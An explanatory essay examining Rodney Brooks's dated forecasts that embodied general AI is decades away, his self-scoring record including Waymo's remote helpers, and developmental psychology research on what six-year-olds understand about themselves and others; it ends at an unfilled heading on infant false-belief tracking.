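# Whether embodied artificial general intelligence is decades away: Rodney Brooks's forecast and the case for and against it

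## What did Rodney Brooks predict, and what would count as embodied general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. An embodied AGI would also have a body, and could learn and do most of the physical and social tasks an ordinary person can, in places it has not seen before. In a stranger's kitchen, for example, it could find the pans, cook a meal and see that the person at the table was upset. Nobody has built such a machine. Some engineers and investors expect one within a few years. Others think it will take decades, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, is among the best known of them.

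According to *Rodney Brooks*, his biography page at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brooks directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and then its larger successor from 1997 to 2007. He co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then Rethink Robotics, which closed in 2018. He is now co-founder and chief technology officer of Robust AI. iRobot, whose board Brooks left in 2011, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and a Chinese company, Shenzhen Picea Robotics, absorbed it, according to Afifi-Sabet in *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks*.

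Robust AI sells a rolling, non-humanoid warehouse robot called Carter. One recent customer, the e-commerce fulfillment provider ShipLab near San Diego, planned to start using Carter in July 2026, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robust.AI announces deployment at e-commerce fulfillment provider ShipLab*. Brooks therefore stands to gain commercially if buyers doubt humanoid robots. He has also built humanoids himself. He was working on them with his MIT students in 1998 and thought then that people would take to them naturally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars, AI chatbots* (2026).

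### The predictions still open

In *My Dated Predictions*, published on 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) put dates on several dozen forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year. Each date has one of three labels. NET ("no earlier than") means the event will not happen before the given year, BY means it will happen by that year, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means it will not happen before 1 January 2050. Some forecasts have both a NET and a BY date, which together form a window.

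Brooks based the 2050 cut-off on his age, not on an estimate of how long any technology will take. He chose a span of 32 years because he would then be 95 and, he suspected, too exhausted to keep arguing about who had been right. He also liked that 32 is a power of two. He gave the same label to a regular Hyperloop service between two cities and to flying cars making up one in a thousand American cars.

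In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) shortened his tables of predictions and closed two robotics forecasts early. The forecasts were for robots that physically help the elderly and robots that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door, and he saw no chance of either before 2028. Five robotics rows still have a total of seven open dates.

| Prediction | Open dates | Brooks's comment in 2018 |
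|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands, "generally available" | NET 2030, BY 2040 ("I hope!") | Widely deployed robot hands had not improved in 40 years, whatever the laboratories showed |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture | On sale at a high price NET 2030, at an affordable one NET 2035 | Robots still struggle badly with things that people find easy |
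| An AI system with "an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Explaining this would take a whole new blog post |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Much harder than most people imagine |
| A robot with a real idea of its own existence, or of the existence of humans as a six-year-old understands them | NIML | None |

The mouse row is the least clear of these. By ongoing existence Brooks means that a system carries its experience forward, so that "no day is the repeat of another day", and in 2018 he thought that no AI system did so. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) came closer to describing such a system, though he did not mention the mouse. He asked for an agent that knows what to expect to be the same as yesterday, what has changed, and what is likely to change tomorrow. He wanted it for machines that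 look after vulnerable people.

A NET ("no earlier than") date is a lower bound. Someone who expects a dog-like robot in 2049 and someone who thinks nobody will ever build one could both agree with Brooks's entry for that robot. He gives no probabilities, and of the predictions still open, only the one about robot hands has a latest date. The table therefore doesn't show his median for the other events, the year by which he thinks each is as likely as not to have happened.

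Brooks does not always treat his "no earlier than" (NET) dates as strict lower bounds. In July he described the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots as "in real danger" because no laboratory had demonstrated the ability. But a delay cannot falsify a forecast that something will come no earlier than 2030, so he seems to treat some NET dates as rough guesses at arrival. If so, he is now more pessimistic than the dates in his table suggest.

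### The six-year-old

The last row bears most directly on general intelligence, and Brooks worded it loosely. The robot must have "any real idea about its own existence, or the existence of humans", and he adds the standard "in the way that a six year old understands humans". Read literally, the "or" means that either kind of understanding would be enough. A robot that understood people as a six-year-old does, but had no notion of itself, would then prove him wrong if it appeared before 2050. This is a bolder forecast than if the row requires both, because Brooks has to be right that neither kind of understanding will arrive by then.

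The child's standard also clearly applies to the robot's understanding of humans, but it may not apply to the robot's idea of itself. That idea need only be "any real idea", which sounds like a low bar. An engineer could argue that a robot arm with an internal model of its own joints has had such an idea for years. Brooks would presumably reply that this is not a *real* idea, but the row gives no way to decide between them.

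Brooks named no test for either prediction. A panel of dog owners could in principle judge the dog prediction, because it is about how a robot *seems*. The six-year-old prediction is about what a robot *has*, so judging it would require either a behavioural test that both sides accept or some way of looking inside the machine. Without an agreed test, Brooks is left to judge his own forecasts. He predicted in the same post that people would claim that things he had ruled out had already happened, and that he would have to argue back.

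When Brooks wrote the row, 2050 was 32 years away. He has not changed the date, and about 23 years remain, so his forecast has gone from more than three decades to more than two. Anyone who says today that such a robot is at least thirty years away is going further than Brooks does in his table.

"Embodied AGI is decades away" is thus an interpretation of these rows. The sentence is not in Brooks's table, and no row describes a machine that can do most of what a person can. But the text around the table supports the interpretation. In 2018 Brooks told readers to expect, for a very long time, "point solutions" (machines that each do one job) rather than a general intelligence that could suddenly do all sorts of things. He said we were less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, and immediately admitted that he had made the figure up. He plainly holds the general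 view, but he gives dates only for the specific predictions in the rows.

### Situated and embodied machines

Brooks uses "embodied" more narrowly than most people now do. He returns to his 1991 definitions of "situated" and "embodied", under which a machine can be one, both or neither. A robot is situated if it responds to the world as it is here and now, rather than working from an abstract description of it. A robot is embodied if it has a body that acts on the world and immediately senses the result.

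A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither embodied nor situated. Brooks imagines a robot that is embodied but not situated. Somebody throws it into the air, and it swings its limbs to cancel its spin until it lands in a net. Its only sensor measures its own motion, so it can sense the effect of every movement but nothing about its surroundings.

A talking robot face is the reverse case. Brooks calls it situated but "not really embodied". It has cameras and microphones and adapts its words, tone and expression to the person in front of it, but it never pushes against anything. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would presumably belong in the same class if it had a camera and an animated face. Brooks's example of a machine that is both situated and embodied is Carter, which steers around moving people, reacts safely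 when someone grabs any part of it, and follows a light push on its handle however heavy its load.

That last example is Brooks's own product. It also shows that a machine needs little intelligence to be situated and embodied, since a good warehouse cart is both. These properties may be necessary for general intelligence in a body, but they are far from sufficient.

Some useful robots can do without embodiment in this sense. Brooks cites suction grippers, which pick packages out of jumbled piles. The soft cup bends to fit the package and suction holds it, so once the robot has chosen a spot and a cup, it needs almost no feedback from touch. These grippers have improved a good deal since 2018, while jointed hands have improved very slowly. He sees no such shortcut in elder care, where a robot has to control the swing of a closing door, support someone who reaches out to avoid a fall, and take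 things the person holds out to it.

### AGI with a body and without one

Definitions of AGI differ on whether they include physical tasks. Some require a system to carry out such tasks, such as putting together an object from instructions. Others compare the machine with people only in jobs that consist mainly of thinking, reading and writing. Everyday usage often follows the second kind. For example, Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes general-purpose robots as "artificial general intelligence, freed from the screen", suggesting that the intelligence came first and the body later. The article calls the prospect "tantalisingly close", but cautions that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

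Whether AGI is decades away can depend on how it is defined. A program could match people at every desk job without fulfilling Brooks's dog or six-year-old predictions, because both are about robots. Someone who called that program AGI would not be contradicting him.

Embodied general intelligence requires more than the definitions based on desk jobs do, and its requirements differ from those in the last row of Brooks's table. The machine needs ordinary competence, not the skill of a surgeon or a gymnast. The harder condition is that it must cope with places it has not seen before. Brooks's comparisons with children help illustrate this. He observes that children of three or four can find their way around a cluttered house on their first visit, and that by four they can open doors with unfamiliar handles. A nine-year-old could do nearly everything a delivery driver does, with lighter parcels.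 He says the humanoids that dance and somersault in videos do so on hard floors, after practice tuned to exactly those floors.

The definition doesn't require consciousness or an idea of one's own existence, so a robot could be generally intelligent in this sense without meeting the criterion in the six-year-old row. A robot could also meet that criterion and still be unable to hold a plate without dropping it.

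### The sceptical case in four premises

Brooks's reasons are spread over several posts. Put in order, they make an argument with four premises:

1. General embodied intelligence needs a child's understanding and a child's hands.
2. Today's robots have neither.
3. Present methods will not supply them.
4. New methods take decades to find and deploy.

The first premise connects the table to the conclusion. Brooks's dates would allow capable home robots on sale from 2030 and good hands by 2040. If hands and a sense of direction were enough for most human tasks, the table would be compatible with embodied general intelligence in the 2030s. Only the need for a child's understanding pushes the date past 2050. It is easier to believe that a robot needs this understanding to lift a frightened old man out of the bath than to stack shelves at night. The premise is reasonable because the definition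 covers social tasks as well as physical ones, but it is weakest for work like shelf-stacking, where most of the robots' early customers are likely to be.

Brooks has become more pessimistic about robot hands since 2018. In 2025 he wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of humanoids in real use would stay "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This is still compatible, though only just, with dexterous hands being generally available by 2040.

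People can check the second premise now, and they disagree about it. Hindustan Times says the best robot hands match or exceed the human hand in dexterity, which may be true of the mechanism. Brooks is talking about what a robot can do with that mechanism. According to the Los Angeles Times, he complains that no company has shown a hand that can grasp objects the robot cannot see, or handle several small objects at once.

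Brooks holds the third premise more firmly in some cases than in others, and he is categorical about hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions of dollars or more that investors are spending to train them. One reason, which he gave in January 2026 in what he called the most important sentence of his post, is that this training ignores or tries to cancel out a robot's forces and inertias, and so leaves a machine that is merely situated.

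Brooks is much more careful about machine learning as a whole. *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026) compares it with steam power, which transformed one industry after another for about two centuries and then, around 1900, stopped being the best answer to new problems. He writes that current methods "may run out of steam" too, and he does not claim to know when. That possibility is a good reason to fund alternatives, but it falls well short of showing that present methods cannot produce a six-year-old's understanding, and the argument depends on that claim.

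Brooks supports the fourth premise in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, where he allows ten to twenty years for a new research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and longer for some. Software then typically takes another twenty years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer still. The row on hands is about general availability, so both stages matter there. The six-year-old row is about a single robot, so one machine in one laboratory in 2049 would falsify it, however long deployment takes.

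Ten to twenty years of research would also fit into the 23 years left before 2050 if the right idea turned up soon or already exists. Brooks allows for that possibility elsewhere. In 2018 he expected the next big thing in AI to grow out of papers already published, and he points out that large language models did. His forecast of a date after 2050 therefore also depends on the belief that the idea behind a child's understanding is much more remote than ideas usually are. He held that belief in 2018, when he wrote that the field had no real notion of how to get from 1% of the way to 5%.

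## How does Brooks arrive at his dates, and how have earlier ones held up?

Brooks's table includes reasons for some of the dates, but no calculations. In January 2026 he explained that he had been estimating how fast different kinds of change happen, drawing on the 42 years he had spent watching AI and robotics by 2018. The dates are therefore one specialist's judgement. How much weight they deserve depends on whether he is right about those speeds and on how his earlier dates have turned out.

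### Four speeds

Brooks distinguishes between how fast researchers develop new ideas, how fast hype spreads, how fast people adopt a technology on a large scale, and how fast fundamental changes work through the economy. He thinks forecasters go wrong by inferring one speed from another. For example, they see a laboratory method improve every few months and expect warehouses and hospitals to change as quickly.

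Brooks uses neural networks, the learning programs behind today's AI, as his example of slow research. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, and by 1960 researchers had settled on the simple artificial neuron that programs still use. Deep networks, which stack many layers of these neurons, overtook older methods of labelling images only in 2012, and large language models took another decade. Brooks counts this as sixty years of research. Once a method works well in the laboratory, he says, a "gold rush" often follows, with a major tweak to the same basic idea every six months or so. People who start paying attention then don't see the slow work that came before.

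Hype can spread within a year. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but by August 2026 nearly all the AI advertisements he saw on them were for agents. Adoption is slower. Work on the free operating system Linux began in 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes even longer. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2012 he first rode in a forerunner of the robotaxis run by Waymo, a company that grew out of Google. At the end of 2025, Waymo served five American cities.

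The length of these histories depends on the starting date Brooks chooses. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind large language models, came out in 2017, and ChatGPT was famous by the end of 2022. The process took less than six years if counted from 2017, but more than sixty if counted from 1960. The starting date is easy to choose in hindsight, but nobody can choose it for an idea that has not yet succeeded. If researchers published the early work that will lead to a childlike robot mind decades ago, much of the wait may already be over.

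Hardware sometimes spreads quickly. Brooks lists the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket among the things he missed. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an increase of about 38% a year, which he calls a very high rate for any complex technology. But the Falcon 9 was already reliable in 2018, so its growth shows how fast a company can scale up a machine that works, and general-purpose home robots have not reached that stage.

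Brooks gave a more specific rule for robots in January 2025. After a robot first performs a task in the laboratory, he allows at least ten years of steady improvement before it succeeds 99.9% of the time at low cost, and ten more years for each further nine (to 99.99%, and so on). He says real work requires four, five or six nines. A robot that did a hundred tasks a day would fail about once every ten days at three nines, and about once every hundred days at four.

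His 2018 dates are much less cautious than this rule. He allowed four years between the earliest demonstration of a robot that can get around a cluttered home (2026) and the earliest expensive product (2030), and only three years for parcel delivery. Under the rule, a home robot that worked in a laboratory in 2026 would reach three nines in 2036 at the earliest. Perhaps he assumed in 2018 that the first buyers would tolerate frequent failures. If he didn't, his present view implies later dates than those in his table.

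### The errors he listed in 2017

Some months before he published any of these dates, Brooks (2017) complained in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* of "hysteria" about how powerful AI and robots would become and how quickly. He listed seven common errors in such forecasts, and in January 2025 he picked out four as the most relevant to the excitement about language models and humanoid robots.

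One error is to mistake performance for competence. When a person does one thing well, we can usually guess what else that person can do, but such guesses fail for machines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would be better than them within five years. Brooks replies that we need more radiologists than ever, and that they use the programs as tools. He thinks humanoid robots provoke this error even before they do anything, because a human shape suggests human abilities.

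A related error is to treat a technology as magic. People who cannot explain how it works do not know its limits, so they have no way to rule out any claim about it.

Brooks calls the third error exponentialism, the assumption that other things will improve as steadily as computer chips did. Chips could improve for so long because the circuits of the 1960s used currents many orders of magnitude larger than they needed to tell a 1 from a 0, so engineers could halve those currents repeatedly. Motors are already close to their physical limits. Brooks thinks engineers might halve the size of a robot's motor once and have it still lift the same load, but certainly not twice. This is a good argument against very cheap, very strong robots, but the limits on motors don't limit how fast the software that controls robots can improve.

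The fourth error is overestimating how quickly new technology is deployed, which Brooks illustrates with the internet's addressing system. Engineers planned to replace the old version by about 2003, but in 2024 it still carried more than half of the world's traffic.

A fifth error from the 2017 list, which concerns Amara's law, is more awkward for Brooks. Econlib's interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) opened with the law, named after Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future. It holds that we tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. That supports Brooks's doubts about next year's humanoids, but it is also a reason for caution about his forecasts that the robot dog and the six-year-old are more than twenty years away.

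His November 2026 essay comparing machine learning with steam power is similarly two-sided. Brooks builds it on two sayings, "Things work until they don't" and "Things don't work until they do." He illustrates the first with steam's decline after 1900, and the second with its early history, when engineers used steam to pump water out of mines for 57 years before someone added the separate condenser, a major improvement to the engine. He concludes that all new technologies take decades of sustained effort, and that researchers should start working on the successors to today's methods now.

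The second saying also limits what anyone can infer from failure. Eight years without visible progress on a robot carer are a good reason to expect none on sale in the next eighteen months, but a much weaker reason to expect none by 2048.

### How he marks himself

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. A NET ("no earlier than") date turns green once its year arrives if the event hasn't happened. If it still hasn't happened years later, he may recolour the date a lighter blue, as he did for freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars. In January 2023 he had 14 greens and one red.

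In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers cases where something that looks like a predicted event has happened earlier than he said, but not in the way everyone had expected, usually because people out of sight are helping the machine.

In July 2026, Brooks counted 19 predictions still open, five of them NIML ("not in my lifetime"). The full tables he reprinted that month contain 36 NET dates, ten BY dates, six NIML labels and one date without a label. In about four in five of his forecasts, therefore, Brooks predicts that something will not happen before a certain time.

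In the same post he settled seven dates early. Six were NET dates, and he counted them all as correct. The seventh was a BY date that failed. He had predicted that tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies that sell these flights had not flown since June 2024, and the other had paused its flights for two years. Another BY date, for two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, also failed, because Boeing did not do so until June 2024.

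Two of the six successes were the robotics forecasts about elder care and parcel delivery. In elder care, Brooks sees no demonstration that works repeatedly for even one task, such as helping someone out of bed. In 2018 he expected research funders to respond to ageing populations, but he says they did not.

For parcel delivery, Brooks cites a 2019 film, made by a car manufacturer and a robot company, in which a humanoid robot climbs out of a van and carries a package up three steps. He thinks robots are not much closer to doing this now. The small robots that deliver food do not count, because each delivery still takes at least three people: someone to load the food, the customer to unload it, and a remote operator in case of trouble.

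### Waymo's remote staff

In his table, Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even if only within a limited area, would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not mark himself wrong, because people help the cars remotely.

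Brooks now counts three groups of helpers. Customer agents talk to passengers who report a problem. Remote staff send the car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. These instructions override some of the software's decisions, but the car still does the steering and braking. Gig workers go to the car to fix problems such as a door that a passenger has left open. On its website, Waymo describes its technology as "always in control from pickup to destination", according to the Los Angeles Times.

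Outsiders saw this arrangement at work during a long power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. In a statement that Brooks reprints, the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog and added to the congestion. Brooks reports that stationary Waymos blocked many intersections. Waymo's remedy was to let the cars act more decisively in a power cut. The incident confirms that the cars depended on people, but it also suggests the company had kept some of this help as a precaution and thought it could do with less.

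Robotaxi companies do not advertise how often people step in, though it matters a great deal. In January 2025 Brooks mentioned reports of one intervention every one to two miles, and a year later of one every few miles. In a Hacker News thread debating the number (sashank_1509 and benreesman, 2025), sashank_1509 had heard from friends that it was over 100 miles, and suspected that Brooks would still reject the service if it were 1,000. Another commenter, tsimionescu, suggested that a car that needs help every mile or two is not really driving itself, while one that needs it every 20 or 100 miles is. The posts are anonymous and the 100-mile figure is hearsay, but Brooks's forecast did need a threshold of this kind, and he never set one.

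Brooks had raised his objection before Waymo succeeded. In a January 2019 note, which he reprinted in 2023, he said that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". It is debatable whether occasional advice counts as operating a car. He has a second defence, because the forecast called for arbitrary pick-up and drop-off locations and Waymo's are not quite arbitrary. Waymo chooses where to pick him up, and in two dozen rides in 2025 it rarely dropped him right at his house.

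However, Brooks has not applied the same standard to every forecast. In July he agreed to count services with remote staff towards a different forecast, that driverless taxis would not reach fifty of the hundred biggest American cities before 2028. This made the forecast easier to prove wrong, but he still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. If he made the same concession for the 2032 forecast, his complaint about pick-up and drop-off points would be the only remaining reason not to judge it wrong. His total of 19 open predictions is correct only if it excludes the 2032 forecast, so he has probably filed that one under "hemming and hawing". A harsher judge would call it too pessimistic, since passengers in San Francisco could already hire a car with nobody at the wheel eight years before his date.

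### Two forecasts about AI itself

The robotics table includes a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and does not fall into recognisable patterns. Brooks expected a laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and products in 2025. By January 2024 he thought half of this had happened, because ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation without sounding repetitive but had no memory it could update beyond the text of the conversation. In January 2026 he marked himself "too optimistic". He wrote that such an agent, if built on a language model, would need a memory for events and probably a way to keep updating the model itself. This gap also bears on his open forecast of a system with an ongoing existence.

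Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said large language models fulfilled this prediction, but noted that he had not known what the big thing would be. Brooks admits this and says he was lucky with the year. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

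On Hacker News, sashank_1509 called the prediction "clearly false", because a language model is deep learning on a larger scale rather than something beyond it. Brooks's own later writing supports this objection. He describes language models as many more layers of the same artificial neurons, and his history of neural networks presents them as the latest step in a line of research that includes deep learning. He was right that something very large was coming, and roughly when, but wrong that it would lie beyond deep learning.

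### How much a good record proves

Brooks judges his own predictions. The Los Angeles Times has written about his scorecards in several years, but its columns repeat his own marks. In another copy of the Hacker News thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, qznc and sashank_1509 (2025) both raise the problem of credibility, and qznc recommends posting predictions on an independent platform such as Metaculus, where outsiders settle the questions.

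An outside judge would also want probabilities. A standard measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brooks gives no probabilities, so suppose that a NET date means a 5% chance that the event comes earlier, and that a more optimistic forecaster says 30%.

| | Brooks (5%) | Rival (30%) |
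|---|---|---|
| The event does not come early | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| The event comes early | 0.9025 | 0.49 |

Brooks gains 0.0875 on his rival each time nothing happens and loses 0.4125 each time something comes early, so one early event cancels his lead from nearly five forecasts without one. Over twenty forecasts like these, he would finish ahead if three events came early and behind if four did. A few disputed cases like Waymo's can therefore decide whether his record is better than an optimist's, and under his own marking such cases don't lower his score.

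When an event doesn't happen, that is also weak evidence of Brooks's skill if nobody expected it to happen. Another forecaster who gave it a 5% chance would get the same score as Brooks. His successes are informative only where other people gave the event a much higher chance at the time.

Electric cars are the clearest example. In 2018 Brooks said they would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and many people on social media told him he was far too pessimistic. By January 2023 sales were growing so fast that he thought they might reach 30% in 2026. Brooks puts the 2025 share below 8.5%, and because that figure comes from sales reports, the result hardly depends on his own judgement.

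His forecasts also held up much better than the car industry's. Brooks has kept a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he reports that none had come true by then, or since. He judges them by his own strict definition of self-driving, so someone else might count one or two as correct. Even so, the executives' dates were far off, which is good evidence that Brooks understood deployment better than they did.

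His forecasts for the dog and the six-year-old depend much more on what researchers will discover, and he has been less successful at predicting discoveries. In January 2025 Brooks said it was surprising that language models work as well as they do, and that we do not really understand why. He had put the next big thing at least five years away without knowing what it would be able to do. To forecast the dog and the six-year-old, he has to know what machines will still be unable to do more than twenty years from now, and nothing in his record so far tests that.

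## What does a six-year-old understand about itself and other people?

Brooks was measuring machines against people long before he put a six-year-old in his table. Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998), in *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, took humans as their model because they are the only systems that everyone accepts as intelligent. By 2007 he had four research goals, each with a child's age attached, according to CNET's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007). The goals had not changed eleven years later, when Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018), asked researchers to work towards:

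- a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects
- a four-year-old's understanding of language
- a six-year-old's dexterity
- an eight-year-old's social understanding

A two-year-old can recognise an oddly shaped chair and judge whether a rock would do as a seat. After seeing one drawing of a giraffe, the child will recognise giraffes in photographs and at the zoo. Four-year-olds take turns in conversation, know when a remark is meant for them, and can lie. At six they can tie their shoelaces. By eight they can say what they believe and want, and how another person's beliefs and wishes differ from their own.

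These ages don't quite match the table, where the standard for understanding humans is a six-year-old. The only psychological test Brooks describes for the eight-year-old is the false-belief task, which most children pass before they are five, so a robot that passed only this test would have reached the level of a preschooler.

### Why a child?

Brooks chose children for comparison to avoid mistaking performance for competence. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* describes a 1961 program that outperformed MIT students in first-year calculus but could do nothing else that a student does. Brooks therefore refuses to define his goals by tests, which he expects people to game. He would leave the judgement to informed people who have spent a long time with both the machine and children of the right age.

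He also thinks an intelligent system has to look after its own existence. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not know that it was playing a game or that people exist. Brooks remembers someone remarking that Lee had a cup of coffee to support him, while AlphaGo had 200 engineers.

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), Brooks rated four approaches to AI from one to three on several abilities. Each approach totalled eight or nine points, and he gave a human child 600 to show how far behind he thought the machines were. He suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. The 600 is a joke, not a measurement, and the ratings predate today's language models.

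Brooks explained why he doubts that robots will soon have a sense of self in an earlier essay, *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?* (2017). It links consciousness to a sense of self, the ability to recall episodes from one's own life, and perhaps the ability to predict how one would feel if something happened. He was "pretty sure" that no robot had any of these, partly because hardly anyone was working on them. He contrasts this with robot mapping, where real progress began once hundreds of researchers took up one well-defined problem and kept at it for almost twenty years. His forecast therefore depends partly on how many researchers work on giving robots a sense of self.

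### The child's idea of itself

Psychologists usually test self-recognition by secretly putting a mark on a child's face and watching what the child does at a mirror. Beulah Amsterdam tried this with 88 children between 3 and 24 months old in *Mirror Self-Image Reactions Before Age Two* (1972). Babies under a year treated the reflection as a playmate. Of those aged 20 to 24 months, 65% showed that they recognised themselves, for instance by touching the mark on their own nose.

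Passing the mirror test shows that a child connects the image with its own body, but not that it knows it has a life of its own. Failing shows even less. *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition* (Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues, 2011) reports that only two of 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and six years passed a version of the test. Nobody concludes from this that Kenyan six-year-olds lack a self. The children who failed may have been unsure what the unfamiliar adults wanted, or may not have cared about a mark. Dogs also fail the test, but Brooks thinks they have some memory of particular events, since a dog may be upset when it sees its owner pack a bag.

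A delay makes the task harder. In *Self-Recognition in Young Children Using Delayed versus Live Feedback* (Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux, 1996), an adult secretly put a sticker on each child's head during filming, and the children watched the film a few minutes later. Most four-year-olds reached up for the sticker. Two-year-olds did not, and few of the younger three-year-olds did, although children of that age recognise themselves in a mirror. To pass, a child has to understand that the sticker they see on their head in the film is still there now.

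Children begin to talk about their own past and future at about the same age. In *Recalling Yesterday and Predicting Tomorrow* (2005), Busby and Suddendorf asked children to name something they had done the day before and something they would do the next day, and parents checked the answers. Most four- and five-year-olds could do both, but only a minority of three-year-olds could.

A child who talks about tomorrow might only be remembering the usual routine, so Suddendorf, Nielsen and von Gehlen (2011) tested whether children could prepare for a future problem. In *Children's Capacity to Remember a Novel Problem and to Secure Its Future Solution*, they showed children a locked box, took them to another room, and after fifteen minutes let them choose one object to take back. Four-year-olds chose the box's key more often than chance would predict, but three-year-olds did not. This comes close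 to what Brooks means by an ongoing existence, because the child remembers a problem from one situation to the next without a reminder.

Even five-year-olds plan imperfectly. Atance and Meltzoff (2006), in *Preschoolers' Current Desires Warp Their Choices for the Future*, made children thirsty by feeding them pretzels and then asked what they would like the next day. Most chose water, although children who weren't thirsty preferred pretzels. A robot held to a child's standard should be allowed similar mistakes.

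### The child's idea of other people

Babies learn to follow other people's attention in their first year. In *The Capacity for Joint Visual Attention in the Infant*, Scaife and Bruner (1975) had an adult face a baby, then silently turn to look to one side. About 30% of babies between two and four months looked the same way, as did all those between 11 and 14 months. Joint attention in the full sense also requires that both people know they are looking at the same thing. Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004) found signs of this in *Twelve-Month-Olds Point to Share Attention and Interest*. When babies pointed at something and the adult looked only at the object, or only at the baby, they kept trying. They were satisfied when the adult looked back and forth and showed interest.

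The looking part is easy to imitate. Brooks describes a demonstration from around 2000 of Kismet, a robot head built by his student Cynthia Breazeal. A visitor told Kismet that he wanted to show it his watch, and Kismet looked straight at the watch. It did this because it followed movement, and the man had tapped the watch in the middle of its field of view. Kismet understood no English and knew nothing about watches.

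By 18 months, children can tell what someone is trying to do and help them do it. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 toddlers in ten situations where an adult had trouble. For example, he dropped a clothes peg and reached for it, or bumped into a cupboard door with his hands full. In the control versions, he threw the peg down on purpose, or bumped into the cupboard while doing something else. He never directly asked for help or rewarded it. Twenty-two of the 24 toddlers helped at least once, usually within ten seconds, before he had looked at them or named the problem. They helped much less in the control versions, so they were not simply fetching whatever fell. Three young chimpanzees also handed over objects that a person was reaching for, but did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem.

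A helper can succeed by seeing what someone wants, but the false-belief task requires the child to track what someone wrongly believes. In the version Brooks describes, a person sees a toy elephant in Box A and leaves the room, and the experimenter moves it to Box B while the child watches. The child then has to say where the person will look for it after returning.

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) combined 178 studies of such tasks in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. At two and a half, more than 80% of children gave the wrong answer, saying that the person would look where the object really was. At 44 months they were right half the time. After that, the odds of a correct answer multiplied by about 2.94 with each year of age, so for a child aged *a* months

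odds = 2.94^((*a* − 44)/12), and the chance of a correct answer = odds/(1 + odds).

This gives 75% at 56 months. Extending it to the sixth birthday gives about 93%, though most of the children studied were younger. Children did better when the story involved a deliberate trick or when they helped to move the object, but these changes helped children of different ages about equally. It is therefore hard to explain the improvement with age by saying that younger children misunderstood a badly worded question.

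At about six, children begin to understand beliefs about beliefs. In a story from Perner and Wimmer's *"John Thinks That Mary Thinks That…"* (1985), John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. Mary goes home for money, and the driver tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way, the driver meets Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't know that. John then hears that Mary has gone to buy an ice cream, and the experimenter asks the child where John thinks she has gone. The right answer is the park, although Mary and the child both know the van has moved. Six- and seven-year-olds could answer correctly when the experimenter prompted them to think about what John knew. In later studies with simpler stories, most five-year-olds passed, so part of the difficulty was remembering the plot.

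This ability best separates a six-year-old from a four-year-old. People need it to plan a surprise party or to see that one person has misjudged what another knows.

### Do infants already track false beliefs?

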